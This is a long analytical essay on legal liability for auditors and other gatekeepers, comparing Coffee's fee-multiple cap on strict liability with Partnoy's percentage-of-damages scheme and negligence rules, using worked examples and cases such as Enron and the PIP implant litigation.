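# Strict liability for gatekeepers, capped at a multiple of their fees

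## The proposal and the problem it answers

Strict liability with a fee-multiple cap is a proposed rule for auditors and other private firms whose approval investors rely on. Suppose an auditor earns $1 million a year from a client and approves its accounts, and the client turns out to be fraudulent. If the cap is ten times the annual fee, the auditor owes investors up to $10 million for their losses, even if it did its work carefully. Investors who lost $4 million in total can recover all of it from the auditor, but if they lost $400 million, they get $10 million and must seek the rest from others.

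In *Gatekeeper Failure and Reform* (2004), the Columbia law professor John Coffee proposed this rule for auditors after the American energy company Enron collapsed in an accounting scandal in 2001. Frank Partnoy of the University of San Diego had published a rival scheme three years before Coffee's. Partnoy's reply, *Strict Liability for Gatekeepers* (2004), sets out Coffee's terms and disputes several of them, though the two agreed about what had gone wrong. A legislature could apply the same rule to any paid certifier, including AI evaluators, the outside organisations that test AI models or audit their developers.

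### Why reputation seemed to be enough

A gatekeeper is a private firm that checks a client's product or statements for others and can withhold its approval. Auditors are the standard example. Credit rating agencies and the investment banks that bring new shares to market also count, and so do lawyers under most definitions. Some scholars define the role by the power to block a transaction, others by the act of vouching for someone. Cunningham (2007), in *Beyond Liability*, combines these definitions by describing a gatekeeper as a firm that pledges its reputation to investors and keeps a client out of the market by refusing that pledge. A gatekeeper that cannot get a false statement corrected generally resigns quietly or declines to sign, whereas a whistleblower goes to the authorities or the public.

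The client usually chooses and pays the gatekeeper, which seems bad for investors, but for years many legal scholars believed that the gatekeeper's concern for its reputation protected them. A company selling shares for the first time has no record that buyers can trust, and buyers cannot easily check its figures themselves. So it hires an auditor with many clients and decades of work behind it, and in effect borrows that auditor's reputation, which is useful only while investors trust it. One client's fee is a small part of the auditor's income, and exposure in one fraud puts the rest at risk, so they argued that a sensible auditor would never sell a false certificate. In *DiLeo v. Ernst & Young*, a 1990 federal appeals decision, Judge Frank Easterbrook likewise reasoned that an accounting firm would be irrational to join in a client's fraud. *Why Do Auditors Fail?* (Coffee 2019) cites the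 decision as a judicial endorsement of this model. Some scholars went further and argued that gatekeepers needed no legal liability at all.

In 2001 Partnoy, in *Barbarians at the Gatekeepers?*, made two objections to the argument that reputation keeps gatekeepers honest. The first was that the argument should apply equally to their clients. A company that means to raise money again also has a reputation to protect, and if that kept companies honest, nobody would need gatekeepers. Scholars who rejected the argument for companies accepted it for gatekeepers without saying why. Fox (2008), in *Gatekeeper Failures*, a review of Coffee's book on the subject, answers that a gatekeeper has more to lose and less to gain from a false statement than its client does. Partnoy's second objection, which is harder to answer, is that a rational firm treats its reputation like any other asset and will run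 it down whenever that is profitable. Whether it is profitable depends on how much the firm stands to gain and lose, and those amounts changed in the 1990s.

Coffee's *Understanding Enron* describes the change in terms of acquiescence, which means knowingly passing a client that should fail, in order to keep its business. Over the decade, the expected cost of lawsuits over acquiescence fell while the expected benefit of acquiescence rose. Much of the benefit came from consulting. One study of 1,240 American companies, which Partnoy cites, found an average annual audit fee of $1.3 million and an average consulting fee of $3.2 million, so an auditor who annoyed the management could lose far more than the audit. Managers hired and fired the auditor, and they had more to gain from flattering accounts because they took more of their pay in stock options. Inside the audit firm, as Fox points out,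 a partner who brought in large billings prospered, and bore at most a fraction of the damage if the firm's reputation suffered. The profession had also lobbied Congress successfully, and the risk of being sued had shrunk.

Other commentators blamed a decline in business morals. Coffee (2004), in *What Caused Enron?*, objected that inferring such a decline from the number of scandals assumes what needs to be proved. His own account at least has parts that can be checked separately. Reputation may still have had some effect, though. A disproportionate share of the failures belonged to a single firm, Arthur Andersen, and Fox notes that a badly run firm can survive for some time before the market removes it. Coffee himself thought that Andersen would have gone out of business even without the criminal indictment that destroyed it. On that reading, reputation did punish Andersen, but too late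 for the shareholders of Enron and of WorldCom, the telecommunications company that was Andersen's other spectacular failure.

According to Coffee, an international forum of audit regulators reported in 2017 that its members had still found deficiencies in 40 percent of the audits they inspected, down from 47 percent in 2014. A deficient audit has not necessarily missed a fraud, and the figure is better evidence of inadequate work than of complicity. Coffee attributes the deficiencies to many managements' preference for a "deferential and perfunctory" audit, which gives auditors little reason to compete on quality, so they compete by cutting costs.

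### What damages can add, and where they fail

If reputation is too weak, the law can add the threat of damages under one of two standards. Under negligence, a gatekeeper pays for harm only if it took less care than the law requires, while under strict liability it pays whether or not it was careless. American securities law mostly held gatekeepers to a version of negligence, under which a firm could avoid liability by showing that it had investigated with due diligence. Coffee and Partnoy both wanted auditors to lose that defence, largely because courts spend a lot of money deciding whether an auditor met a vague standard.

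The economic case for full liability is that it gives a gatekeeper reason to take the precautions that save investors more than they cost. Suppose a client's fraud would cost investors $100 million, and an extra audit test costing $50,000 would lower the chance of missing it by 0.1 percentage points. On average the test saves investors $100,000. An auditor that would have to pay the whole $100 million saves the same amount by running the test, so it does so out of self-interest. If the test cost $200,000, the auditor would rightly skip it, because it would cost more than it saved. No regulator has to work out which tests are worthwhile, because the auditor, which knows most about the matter, bears the investors' loss and so weighs it in full against the cost of each test.

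That holds only while the auditor can pay. Coffee reports that in 2018 an American court ordered PricewaterhouseCoopers to pay $625.3 million for failing to detect a $2.3 billion fraud at Colonial Bank in Alabama. Few audit fees are anywhere near that large. Under uncapped strict liability, a firm would owe such sums even for frauds that no reasonable audit would have caught. Managers at Aurora Foods allegedly disabled the auditors' accounting software and kept a second set of books. Partnoy remarks that uncovering that fraud would have been very costly for any gatekeeper.

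The problem with gatekeeper liability is the single enormous loss, not higher fees in themselves. Fox, who would make investment banks certify companies' regular filings under threat of liability for poor diligence, predicts that their fees would cover the expected judgments and thinks good disclosure is worth the price. But a firm that cannot spread or insure an enormous loss must either risk bankruptcy, refuse a class of clients, or leave the market. When Coffee and Partnoy wrote, only four large audit firms remained, and one more failure would have left the biggest companies with three to choose from. Partnoy favours strict liability but calls it "draconian" without limits, because it would deter too much and make gatekeeping unprofitable.

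Very large awards would also deter less than their size suggests, because a firm can be judgment-proof, meaning that it owns too little to pay the damages it could owe. A firm with $500 million in assets would lose everything in a $500 million judgment, so the threat of a $5 billion judgment adds no deterrence. A firm's assets therefore limit its liability in practice even when the law sets no limit, and that limit is lowest for thinly capitalised firms. This is why Fox would set minimum capital requirements for his certifying banks, to keep out what he calls "fly-by-night" operators. A statutory cap replaces this accidental limit with one that the legislature has chosen.

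### Coffee's terms

Coffee would make the gatekeeper an insurer of its own certification, with "a policy that is capped at a realistic level", as Partnoy quotes him. The gatekeeper would pay when the certified statements prove false in a way that brings liability, regardless of how it did its work. The cap would be a multiple, for example ten, of the highest annual revenue the gatekeeper has recently received from that client. Using the highest year stops a firm from reducing its exposure by billing little in the year before a fraud comes to light.

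Partnoy describes the multiple in one place as a cap and in another as a floor. The two descriptions are consistent if the law sets the minimum cap a gatekeeper may have. A firm that hoped to attract clients by accepting more liability for its work could apparently offer a higher cap and buy more insurance. Elsewhere, Partnoy treats the multiple as a flat sum, due however small the fraud. That rule would differ from the one in the opening example, where the auditor never pays more than the investors lost, so a drafter should specify in the text which one is meant.

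Partnoy also reports that Coffee would let the parties arrange insurance or indemnification. Both need careful drafting. If an outside insurer covers the whole $10 million, the rule loses most of its deterrent effect unless the premiums depend on the auditor's conduct. An indemnity from the client is worse, because the company being audited would be promising to bear the cost of a failed audit, though a client ruined by its own fraud may be unable to pay.

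The proposal excludes lawyers, for whom Coffee appears to prefer fault-based liability. Cunningham places auditors and lawyers at opposite ends of the range of gatekeepers, because lawyers take a leading part in designing transactions and writing disclosures, while auditors review and test what others have prepared. Partnoy accepts the exclusion for the sake of argument but observes that many of the reasons for strict liability also apply to lawyers.

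Coffee gives two reasons for the cap. One is that it would bankrupt fewer gatekeepers. He considered potential liabilities so large that auditors could not sensibly recover the cost through fees, and he offered the example of a very large company whose shares lose $50 billion in value, a tenth of which would be $5 billion. Partnoy replied that companies pay out far less than their shareholders lose: average settlements in securities class actions ranged from $14.7 million to $24.3 million between 2000 and 2002, if one leaves out the $3.5 billion that settled the case against the company Cendant. The averages do not quite meet the point, because it takes only one case of Cendant's size to ruin an audit firm, and the cap exists for that case. (Partnoy's own scheme, which ties the gatekeeper's payment to a percentage of what the client pays, has other ways of dealing with it.)

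The other reason for the cap is that legislators would pass a capped rule more readily than an open-ended one. The history of the 1990s partly supports this. Fox attributes much of the fall in auditors' legal risk to the profession's organised influence in Congress, and a profession that had won those protections would hardly have accepted strict liability without some limit on how much it could owe.

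### Two jobs for one rule

Fox defines "gatekeeper failure" as verifying a statement that the gatekeeper "knows, or through reasonable effort could know, is false or misleading". This covers both acquiescence, where the gatekeeper verifies a statement it knows is false or misleading, and a lack of care, where it puts too little effort and money into finding faults it does not yet know of. Liability can deter acquiescence and induce care, but the amount of liability needed for one has little to do with the amount needed for the other.

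An auditor who acquiesces does so to keep the client's business, which in the opening example is worth $1 million a year. Suppose passing accounts it knows to be false raises the auditor's chance of having to pay by 20 percentage points. With a $10 million cap, acquiescence then costs it $2 million on average, so the auditor is better off losing the client. This holds whether investors stand to lose $20 million or $2 billion, because the auditor acquiesces to keep the fee, and the cap rises with the fee. The multiple needed depends on how much acquiescence raises the chance of having to pay and on how many years of business are at stake, but the cap should still be a multiple of the fee.

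A cap on liability weakens an auditor's incentive to take care. The $50,000 audit test was worth $100,000 to investors because it reduced the chance of a $100 million loss by one in a thousand. An auditor whose liability is capped at $10 million saves only $10,000 in expected liability by running the test, and will skip it unless reputation or professional habit provides enough additional incentive. If the possible loss were $1 billion, the test would be worth $1 million to investors but still only $10,000 to the auditor. The shortfall in care therefore grows with the harm, and a cap set as a multiple of the fee would eliminate it only by coincidence.

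Some actual failures are hard to classify. According to Fox's account of Coffee's book, the Andersen team at WorldCom held a brainstorming session and concluded that managers would most likely inflate income by booking running expenses as long-term investments. The team never tested for this, because it wanted to please management and win more consulting work, and the method turned out to be central to the fraud. The auditors did not strictly acquiesce, since they knew of no false entry. But they looked away for the sake of the client's business, and a penalty that outweighed the value of that business would have deterred them much as it deters an auditor who knows of a fraud.

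Ernst & Young was in a different position at HealthSouth, a health-care company. The firm received warnings of a scheme to overstate profits nearly a year before the scheme came to light, but Partnoy notes that the audit partners could not confirm it. If they were honestly unsure, they had to decide how much more to spend on investigating. The right amount depended on how much investors stood to lose, which nobody could work out from the audit fee.

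## Strict liability or negligence when damages are capped

The same cap has different effects under strict liability and under negligence, so anyone drafting Coffee's rule has to choose the standard of liability before the multiple. Coffee and Partnoy both chose strict liability. The best-known economic analysis of parties who cannot pay for all the harm they cause points towards negligence, although it assumes that courts can recognise careful work.

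### What strict liability spares the court

Under strict liability, a court need only decide whether the client's certified statements were false and how much investors lost, which avoids the costly argument over whether the auditor met a vague standard. Sher (2006) writes in *Negligence Versus Strict Liability* that Coffee also expects strictly liable gatekeepers to take more precautions and to turn away clients that are too risky.

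The extra precautions that gatekeepers take under strict liability are largely ones a court cannot see. A judge can check whether an auditor wrote to the client's banks to confirm its balances, but the file will show little sign of whether the firm put its best people on the job or whether a partner thought hard about an odd figure. Such effort gives a gatekeeper no defence under negligence, because the court cannot tell whether it was made. Strict liability gives the gatekeeper a reason to make that effort, which lowers the chance of a costly failure.

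Client choice matters because some companies are so hard to check that even careful work often fails. A gatekeeper liable only for negligence can accept such a client, follow the usual procedure and leave investors with the remaining losses, whereas a strictly liable one has to charge for those losses or decline the work.

Critics object that gatekeepers would pay for failures they could not have prevented. Reinier Kraakman, whom Sher cites, warned that underwriters would be punished "for a much wider range of misconduct than they can actually detect". Langenbucher (2026), in *AI Gatekeepers*, reports that auditors lack investigative powers and that, where accounting rules leave managers wide discretion, the auditor may not be the party who can avoid an error at the lowest cost. These objections are strong against unlimited damages but weaker against a limited sum, which the gatekeeper can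 build into its fee and which resembles an insurance claim more than a punishment. But the cap also weakens the incentive that strict liability provides.

### Shavell's result

Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, modelled a party whose assets are worth less than the harm from an accident it might cause. Spending x on care lowers the probability of the accident, p(x), but not the size of the harm, H. The socially best level of care minimises x + p(x)H. Under strict liability the party instead minimises x + p(x)K, where K is the most it can pay. It therefore spends too little on care whenever K is below H, and spends even less as K falls further.

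A legal cap on damages has the same effect as a shortage of assets, so Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan (2005) let the variable K stand for either in *Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers*. If the cap is half the harm, a gatekeeper gains from a precaution only when the precaution saves investors more than twice its cost.

For negligence, Shavell assumes that the court sets due care at the socially best level and can observe what the party did. A party that takes due care owes nothing even if an accident happens, and one that takes less owes up to K. Due care therefore eliminates the party's expected liability under negligence, but only makes liability less likely under strict liability. Because the party gains more from due care under negligence, it takes due care at some values of K that are too low to induce it under strict liability. If K is low enough, taking less than due care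 costs the party less under negligence too, and it then takes the same inadequate care as it would under strict liability. In this model, negligence never produces worse care than strict liability when K is below the harm.

### A worked comparison

Suppose a client's failure would cost investors $100 million, and $1 million of careful checking would cut the probability of failure from 5 percent to 1 percent. The checking saves investors $4 million on average, so the gatekeeper should do it.

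A careless gatekeeper expects to pay 5 percent of the cap under either standard. A careful one spends $1 million on care and, under strict liability, also expects to pay 1 percent of the cap. Strict liability therefore induces care only if the difference, 4 percent of the cap, exceeds $1 million, which means the cap must be above $25 million. Under negligence the careful gatekeeper pays no damages, so care saves it the full 5 percent, and any cap above $20 million is enough. If the client pays a fee of $2 million, these thresholds are 12.5 and 10 times the fee. The table gives the gatekeeper's expected total cost, in millions of dollars, at three possible caps.

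| Cap (multiple of the fee) | Careless, either standard | Careful, strict liability | Careful, negligence | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $15 million (7.5) | 0.75 | 1.15 | 1.00 | No care under either |
| $22 million (11) | 1.10 | 1.22 | 1.00 | Care under negligence only |
| $30 million (15) | 1.50 | 1.30 | 1.00 | Care under both |

Coffee's illustrative multiple of ten would set the cap here at $20 million, which is at the threshold of what negligence requires and too low for strict liability.

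The gap between the thresholds depends on how much careful work reduces the risk. If it cut the probability only to 3 percent, it would still save investors twice its cost, but strict liability would need a cap above $50 million, or 25 times the fee, while the threshold under negligence would stay at $20 million. If careful work removed nearly all the risk, the thresholds would be almost the same. Negligence therefore has the greatest advantage when even careful gatekeepers miss a lot.

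Similar reasoning applies to acquiescence. If courts apply a negligence rule accurately, a gatekeeper that does honest work can expect to pay no damages, which makes acquiescence more expensive relative to honest work.

Investors pay for this advantage. After careful work, there is still a 1 percent chance of losing $100 million, an expected loss of $1 million. Under negligence, investors bear all of it, and the gatekeeper's fee doesn't reflect it. Shavell points out that parties who escape liability by taking care will engage in risky activities too often, which for a gatekeeper means accepting clients that are too hard to check. Strict liability only partly corrects this when damages are capped. With a $30 million cap, the gatekeeper bears $300,000 of the expected loss and investors bear the other $700,000.

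### Harm that care would not have prevented

In Shavell's model, a careless party pays for every accident, including those that would have happened even with proper care. Real defendants often argue that proper care would have made no difference, and if courts accept this argument, negligence can lose its advantage over strict liability. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan add to the model the requirement that carelessness caused the accident. They find that negligence then produces the same care as strict liability when care lowers only the probability of harm and the law caps damages.

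In the example, one in five of the failures that follow careless checking would have happened even with careful checking. If the gatekeeper does not pay for those, carelessness costs it 4 percent of the cap instead of 5, and the threshold under negligence rises from $20 million to $25 million.

Some checking reduces the size of a loss rather than its probability, as when an auditor exposes a fraud in its second year rather than its fifth. Suppose a fraud has a 5 percent chance of occurring whatever the auditor does, and careful work costing $1 million would limit the loss to $20 million instead of $100 million. Under strict liability, the careful auditor expects to pay $1 million in damages as well as $1 million for care, so care is worthwhile only if the cap is above $40 million. Under negligence, the careful auditor owes no damages, so a cap above $20 million is enough. Dari-Mattiacci and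 Mangan find that negligence keeps its advantage in cases like this one even with the causation requirement.

A drafter who chooses negligence should state whether a careless gatekeeper owes the whole loss up to the cap or only the harm that care would have prevented. Liability for the whole loss gives the gatekeeper a reason to take care at lower caps than the narrower rule does. American law on public share offerings leans towards whole-loss liability because, as Sher notes, investors who sue an underwriter (the investment bank that sells the shares) need not prove a causal link.

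### When courts disagree about care

Negligence works as Shavell describes only if gatekeepers know what the law requires of them and courts can tell whether they have complied. The litigation over breast implants made by the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) shows how badly these conditions can fail. PIP filled its implants with low-grade industrial silicone instead of the medically approved kind. It had hired TÜV Rheinland, a German testing company, as its "notified body", the private certifier whose assessment allowed PIP to sell the implants in the European Union. A plaintiff in the German courts argued that TÜV had made no unannounced inspections and that checking PIP's delivery notes and invoices would have exposed the fraud.

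Langenbucher recounts that in 2017 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that the governing directive imposed no general duty to make unannounced inspections, examine individual devices or review business records. The court also held that a certifier's duties exist to protect patients, but that national law determines when a breach leads to damages. Germany's highest civil court then cleared TÜV, reasoning that the company was entitled to rely on the documents PIP supplied. French courts found TÜV negligent for issuing certificates without sufficient diligence, making compensation possible for thousands of victims.

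A certifier deciding whether to pay for surprise visits could not have known in advance whether skipping them would cost it nothing or a great deal. European rules have since settled the question for medical devices by requiring such visits, but only after a fraud exposed the gap. Other fields face similar uncertainty. Gerner-Beuerle observes in *The Market for Securities and Its Regulation Through Gatekeepers* that the United States, England and Germany each define a securities gatekeeper's duty of care differently. Standards for testing AI systems are even less settled.

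Under strict liability, the courts would not have had to decide whether TÜV's inspections were adequate. They would still have had to decide whether TÜV had certified PIP's declared design and procedures or the implants actually on sale. A strict rule therefore needs to define precisely what the gatekeeper is certifying. Otherwise, lawyers will argue about the scope of the certificate instead of the quality of the checking.

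In the worked example, negligence needs a lower cap than strict liability only if courts misjudge care in fewer than one case in six. This assumes that they err equally often in both directions, excusing some careless gatekeepers and blaming some careful ones. At an error rate of one in ten, negligence needs a cap of about $22.7 million, compared with $25 million for strict liability. At one in five, it needs about $26.3 million. An error rate below one in six is not a demanding target for a mature profession with detailed standards, but the PIP courts disagreed about what the standard was.

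Courts may also demand too much. Langenbucher reports the concern that fear of liability leads gatekeepers to recommend wasteful compliance work. A cap limits this waste, because no gatekeeper will spend more on unnecessary checks than the expected liability those checks remove. In the example, a gatekeeper that already takes sensible care under a $30 million cap has only $300,000 of expected liability left to avoid.

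If gatekeepers insure themselves against strict liability, someone still has to assess their care, because insurance preserves the incentive to take care only when premiums depend on conduct. In Shavell's model, parties that must buy full cover from insurers that cannot observe their precautions take no care. An insurer has some advantages over a court, because it can inspect a gatekeeper's procedures before anything goes wrong and compare them with those of other firms. But if careful auditing is hard to recognise, insurers will have trouble recognising it too.

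### Models built for gatekeepers

Scholars of gatekeeping have added considerations that a general model of accidents leaves out. Writing on gatekeeper liability in 2003, Assaf Hamdani assumed that gatekeepers cannot reliably tell honest clients from dishonest ones, so strict liability raises fees for both. Langenbucher interprets him as saying that negligence is the best standard if regulators are perfectly informed. According to Sher, Hamdani finds strict liability more attractive when the government applies negligence badly and when gatekeepers are good at preventing wrongdoing, and he regards the overall balance as an empirical matter. Both conditions fit the arithmetic above, since negligence needs a higher cap when courts apply it badly, and strict liability needs a lower cap, closer to the negligence figure, when gatekeepers are effective.

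Sher defends negligence for underwriters on different grounds. In his model, investors cannot see how honest a company has been or how hard the lead underwriter, the bank managing the offering, has worked to check it. When the share price later falls, they cannot tell whether bad luck or poor checking was the cause, so an underwriter's reputation is a poor guide to its effort. In a negligence suit, the court has to examine what the underwriter did, and an underwriter that expects this has a reason to check properly. Under strict liability, the court would decide only whether the prospectus was misleading. Sher adds that court scrutiny would encourage a standard checking procedure, which an underwriter has little reason to develop alone because rivals could copy it and clients would press for exemptions.

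This argument depends on courts recognising good checking and on lawsuits going far enough to reveal it. Sher expects the exchange of documents early in a case to reveal a good deal. But Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan note that the vast majority of tort cases settle out of court. Investors may learn little from a settlement. A regulator that inspects gatekeepers and publishes its findings could supply the same information under strict liability.

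*An Analysis of Precaution-Taking Behavior* (Huang, 2023) examines how gatekeepers respond to law enforcement and to each other. Its analysis of strict liability starts from damages equal to the full harm. A gatekeeper liable for that amount relaxes its checks when the authorities deter more wrongdoers and tightens them when enforcement weakens. It also has a reason to be slightly stricter than its competitors so that wrongdoers go to them instead, and this extra strictness costs money without preventing any wrongdoing. Under negligence, gatekeepers mostly keep to the required standard, and their effort is steadier.

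In Huang's analysis, strict liability works better when gatekeepers and clients can bargain, because they can agree on the cheapest adequate level of checking. For instance, they can reuse another gatekeeper's findings, while a fixed standard may force every firm to repeat the work. A fixed standard better protects outsiders, such as communities that suffer when banks refuse too many customers, because the state can take that harm into account when setting the standard. Huang offers these as considerations without concluding which rule is better. The case against strict liability is also weaker for Coffee's rule than for Huang's benchmark, because a cap reduces the money at stake, and gatekeepers with less at stake react less to changes in enforcement.

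### Choosing the standard

Negligence is the better choice where the cap has to stay far below the possible harm, careful work still misses many failures, and the profession has written standards that courts can apply consistently. The statute should then make a careless gatekeeper liable for the whole loss up to the cap. Strict liability is better where the cap is high enough to make care worthwhile, careful work catches nearly every failure, and courts can easily tell whether a certified statement is true. It is also safer where courts cannot agree on what careful checking involves, provided that the legislature can set the higher cap that strict liability requires.

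The legislature could also combine the two by making gatekeepers strictly liable unless they prove that they completed every check on a specified list. This would keep the strong incentive that negligence gives, without the vague due-diligence standard that Coffee and Partnoy objected to. But gatekeepers would have little reason to do anything not on the list, and a list drawn up before the PIP fraud might well have left out surprise inspections.

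## Tying the cap to fees or to damages

Coffee ties the cap to the gatekeeper's fees because he wants the expected penalty to exceed what the gatekeeper stands to gain. Higher fees give a gatekeeper more reason to acquiesce in the client's misconduct, and they also raise the cap. Partnoy prefers to cap the gatekeeper's liability at a percentage of the damages the client pays, so that the penalty rises with investors' losses.

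### Partnoy's percentage scheme

In 2001 Partnoy proposed that Congress abolish the due diligence defence and make gatekeepers strictly liable for material misstatements in offering documents, as the company selling the shares already is. Each gatekeeper could limit its liability to a percentage of what the company pays, agreed in advance and disclosed to investors. If an auditor agreed to 10 percent and its client later paid $50 million to settle a suit over false accounts, the auditor would owe $5 million. The law would set a minimum, perhaps a fixed figure between 1 and 5 percent or the amount of the gatekeeper's fee.

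A gatekeeper would be liable only for its own part of the work, so lawyers and underwriters would generally owe nothing for errors in audited accounts. Partnoy accepted that the parties would still argue over which gatekeeper covered which fraud. But they would have to settle liability only once, for the client, and could then calculate the gatekeeper's share.

The model for this is reinsurance, in which one insurer takes over a stated part of another's risk. In his 2004 reply, Partnoy adds that gatekeepers and clients could copy other reinsurance terms, such as deductibles or percentages that change as the loss grows, and that a gatekeeper could buy insurance for liability above a certain amount. These terms are his answer to the single enormous case that Coffee feared, but they are optional. A percentage alone has no upper limit in dollars. Five percent of the $3.5 billion Cendant settlement,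 for example, would have been $175 million.

In Partnoy's 2001 example, the gatekeeper owes a percentage of what the client actually pays, and a company ruined by its own fraud may pay very little. If the company owes $1 billion but can pay only $20 million, a gatekeeper with a 10 percent share owes $2 million, just when investors most need another source of money. Partnoy himself says that one advantage of gatekeeper liability is that the gatekeeper still has assets when the client's are depleted. To secure that advantage, a statute should apply the percentage to what the client owes, whether or not the client can pay.

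The statute would also have to specify whether the gatekeeper's payment adds to the client's or replaces part of it. Partnoy implies the latter when he argues that a client would pay less if its gatekeeper accepted a higher percentage. Investors in a solvent client would then recover no more in total than they would without the gatekeeper's payment, and a client whose auditor had accepted 10 percent would bear only 90 percent of the cost of its own fraud. If the gatekeeper's payment were additional, the client would remain fully liable but would have less reason to bargain for a high percentage.

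### Whether gatekeepers would accept more than the minimum

The scheme relies on bargaining to raise percentages above the legal minimum. Coffee doubted that bargaining would do this, partly because he thought the four remaining large audit firms were too few to compete by accepting more liability than the law required. Partnoy replied that a few firms can still compete hard on price, and that a new term to compete on would help firms outside the big four. Investors would also see the percentage, whereas companies do not disclose an auditor's hourly rates or how many people it assigns. If the big firms did collude, they could not go below the minimum.

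This reply is hard to reconcile with Partnoy's 2001 objection to a proposal by the law professor Stephen Choi, who wanted gatekeepers to choose their own checking procedures and compete on their quality. Partnoy objected that gatekeepers who could choose among standards had always settled on the same one, and that it didn't matter whether collusion or competition was the cause. By the same reasoning, percentages would converge too, probably at or near the minimum. Smaller firms would also have trouble keeping their promises, because a firm with few assets cannot pay 30 percent of a large settlement.

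Coffee also expected investors to ignore the percentage during a bubble, when few of them read accounts closely. Partnoy answered that a single number is much easier to take in than the footnotes to accounts, and that a policy that works only in calmer years is still worth having. He conceded that Coffee's multiple might work better late in a bubble, because gatekeepers' revenues rise then and the cap rises with them. This concession is substantial because both men were responding to failures that followed the 1990s boom.

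Coffee's remaining objection was that the client's managers would gain little from a high percentage, because it would hardly reduce the company's own liability, and might prefer a gatekeeper with little at stake, who would be easier to talk into risky accounting. Partnoy disputed the first part but called the second "more serious" and gave it as the main reason for a legal minimum. He did not know whether bargaining would push percentages up or down, and acknowledged that managers might in effect bribe gatekeepers with high fees now and low liability later. He thought any liability rule has this problem. It is smaller under Coffee's rule, though, because a higher fee raises the cap.

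Existing contracts give some idea of what the bargaining would produce. Partnoy reports that underwriters consistently persuade their clients to indemnify them against misstatements in offering documents. He took this as evidence that clients and gatekeepers can divide liability by contract. It is also evidence that they put as much of it as possible on the client. A legislature adopting the percentage scheme should therefore expect most gatekeepers to bear little more than the minimum.

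### Small frauds and large ones

Partnoy objects to a fee multiple mainly because it reflects the gatekeeper's gain rather than the harm to society. He starts from a standard principle of deterrence economics that the expected penalty should equal the expected harm. As he reads Coffee's rule, a gatekeeper would owe the same multiple of its fees whether the fraud did $100 of harm or $100 million, and so would take too much care over small frauds and too little over large ones.

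The part of this objection about small frauds is correct only if the gatekeeper owes the full multiple in every case. The table compares that rule with a ceiling set at the same multiple and with a 10 percent share, in millions of dollars. It assumes an audit fee of $1.3 million, a multiple of ten and a client liable for all of investors' losses.

| Investors' loss | Multiple as a sum owed | Multiple as a ceiling | 10 percent share |
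|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 13 | 2 | 0.2 |
| 20 | 13 | 13 | 2 |
| 200 | 13 | 13 | 20 |
| 2,000 | 13 | 13 | 200 |

If the auditor owes the full multiple of $13 million however little investors lost, an audit test that lowers the chance of a $100 fraud by one in a thousand saves the auditor $13,000 on average and saves investors ten cents. If the multiple is a ceiling, the auditor never pays more than investors lost, so for any loss below $13 million its incentive to take care is exactly what Partnoy's principle requires. Coffee's description of an insurance policy with a cap fits the ceiling better.

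A sum owed has one advantage over a ceiling, because it deters acquiescence in small frauds. Suppose an auditor earns $1 million a year from a client, and acquiescence again raises its chance of having to pay by 20 percentage points. If the fraud would cost investors $4 million, acquiescence costs the auditor $800,000 on average under a ceiling, which is less than a year's fee, and $2 million under a sum owed of $10 million. But the harm in such cases is small by definition, and a legislature can deal with them through a separate penalty for knowing approval, without making honest auditors pay $10 million for a minor error in a client's accounts.

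The other half of the objection holds on either reading, because with any cap based on fees, the auditor's care falls further below the level investors need as the harm grows. Under Coffee's rule, a test that lowers the chance of a $2 billion fraud by one in a thousand is worth $13,000 to this auditor. If the auditor were liable for 10 percent of the damages, the same test would be worth $200,000, so the auditor would run many more of the tests that investors need.

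However, the percentage cap falls well short of Partnoy's own principle. An auditor that bears 10 percent of the loss will take a precaution only if it saves investors more than ten times its cost, and one that bears 5 percent only if it saves them more than twenty times its cost. In the example, Partnoy's 10 percent share gives the auditor a stronger reason to take care than Coffee's ceiling does only when the loss exceeds $130 million, so Partnoy's scheme is better only for rare disasters.

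### What the two measures would have cost auditors

Coffee expected a multiple of fees to cost gatekeepers less than a percentage of damages. Partnoy replied that ten times the average audit fee of $1.3 million is $13 million, roughly in line with average securities settlements of about $15 million to $25 million. Counting the average consulting fee of $3.2 million would add another $32 million. He concluded that the two measures need not differ much on average, and that the main difference was in how they would spread liability between small and large frauds.

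The match is looser than it looks. With consulting included, the total is $45 million, about two to three times the average settlement. The settlement figures also cover whole cases, whereas Partnoy's scheme would charge the auditor only a percentage. Five percent of an average settlement is between $0.7 million and $1.2 million, less than a year's audit fee. An auditor would pay $13 million in an average case only if the percentage were between 53 and 88.

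A low percentage would do little to stop acquiescence. The median settlement was much smaller than the average, at between $5.5 million and $6.8 million from 2000 to 2002, and 5 percent of that is about $300,000. A client that paid average audit and consulting fees brought its auditor $4.5 million a year. Even if the auditor were certain to have to pay, the settlement would have to reach $90 million for a 5 percent share to equal one year's revenue from that client.

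In very large cases, however, a cap tied to fees would be lower than one tied to damages. Partnoy notes that a cap of ten times revenue would have limited gatekeeper liability over Enron to a few hundred million dollars. He also cites law professor Donald Langevoort's early 2003 estimate that bankers faced $20 billion to $25 billion in liability from recent financial frauds. Five percent of that is $1 billion to $1.25 billion, which Partnoy thought the leading gatekeepers could have paid without going bankrupt.

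How often the cap limits liability also depends on how harm is defined. If an auditor owed no more than the amount for which the client settled, a $13 million ceiling would not have affected a case with the median settlement. But if the auditor owes investors their full losses, which are usually far larger than the settlement, many more cases will reach the ceiling. A statute that caps damages at a multiple of the fee therefore still has to specify how courts should measure the loss.

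A legislature could combine the two measures. Partnoy's suggestion that the gatekeeper's fee might serve as the legal minimum is one version, with a multiple of one. Suppose an auditor with a $1.3 million fee owed five times that fee or 5 percent of investors' losses, whichever was greater, but never more than the losses. It would pay $6.5 million for a $20 million fraud and $100 million for a $2 billion fraud. The multiple would discourage gatekeepers from going along with fraud in ordinary cases, and the percentage would give them more reason to take care in the largest. Because the percentage has no dollar limit, the rule would also need an absolute ceiling to protect gatekeepers from ruin.

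### A multiple calculated from the gatekeeper's own prediction

Partnoy also objects that a regulator may choose the wrong multiple. He asks why it should be ten, and whether it should change with interest rates, since a gatekeeper weighs possible damages against fees it will receive in future years. He adds that regulators might misunderstand the industry or fail to update the number as practice changed. He is right that ten isn't derived from anything, but neither is a minimum of 1 or 5 percent. If most gatekeepers would carry the minimum, the legislature has to get that number right as well.

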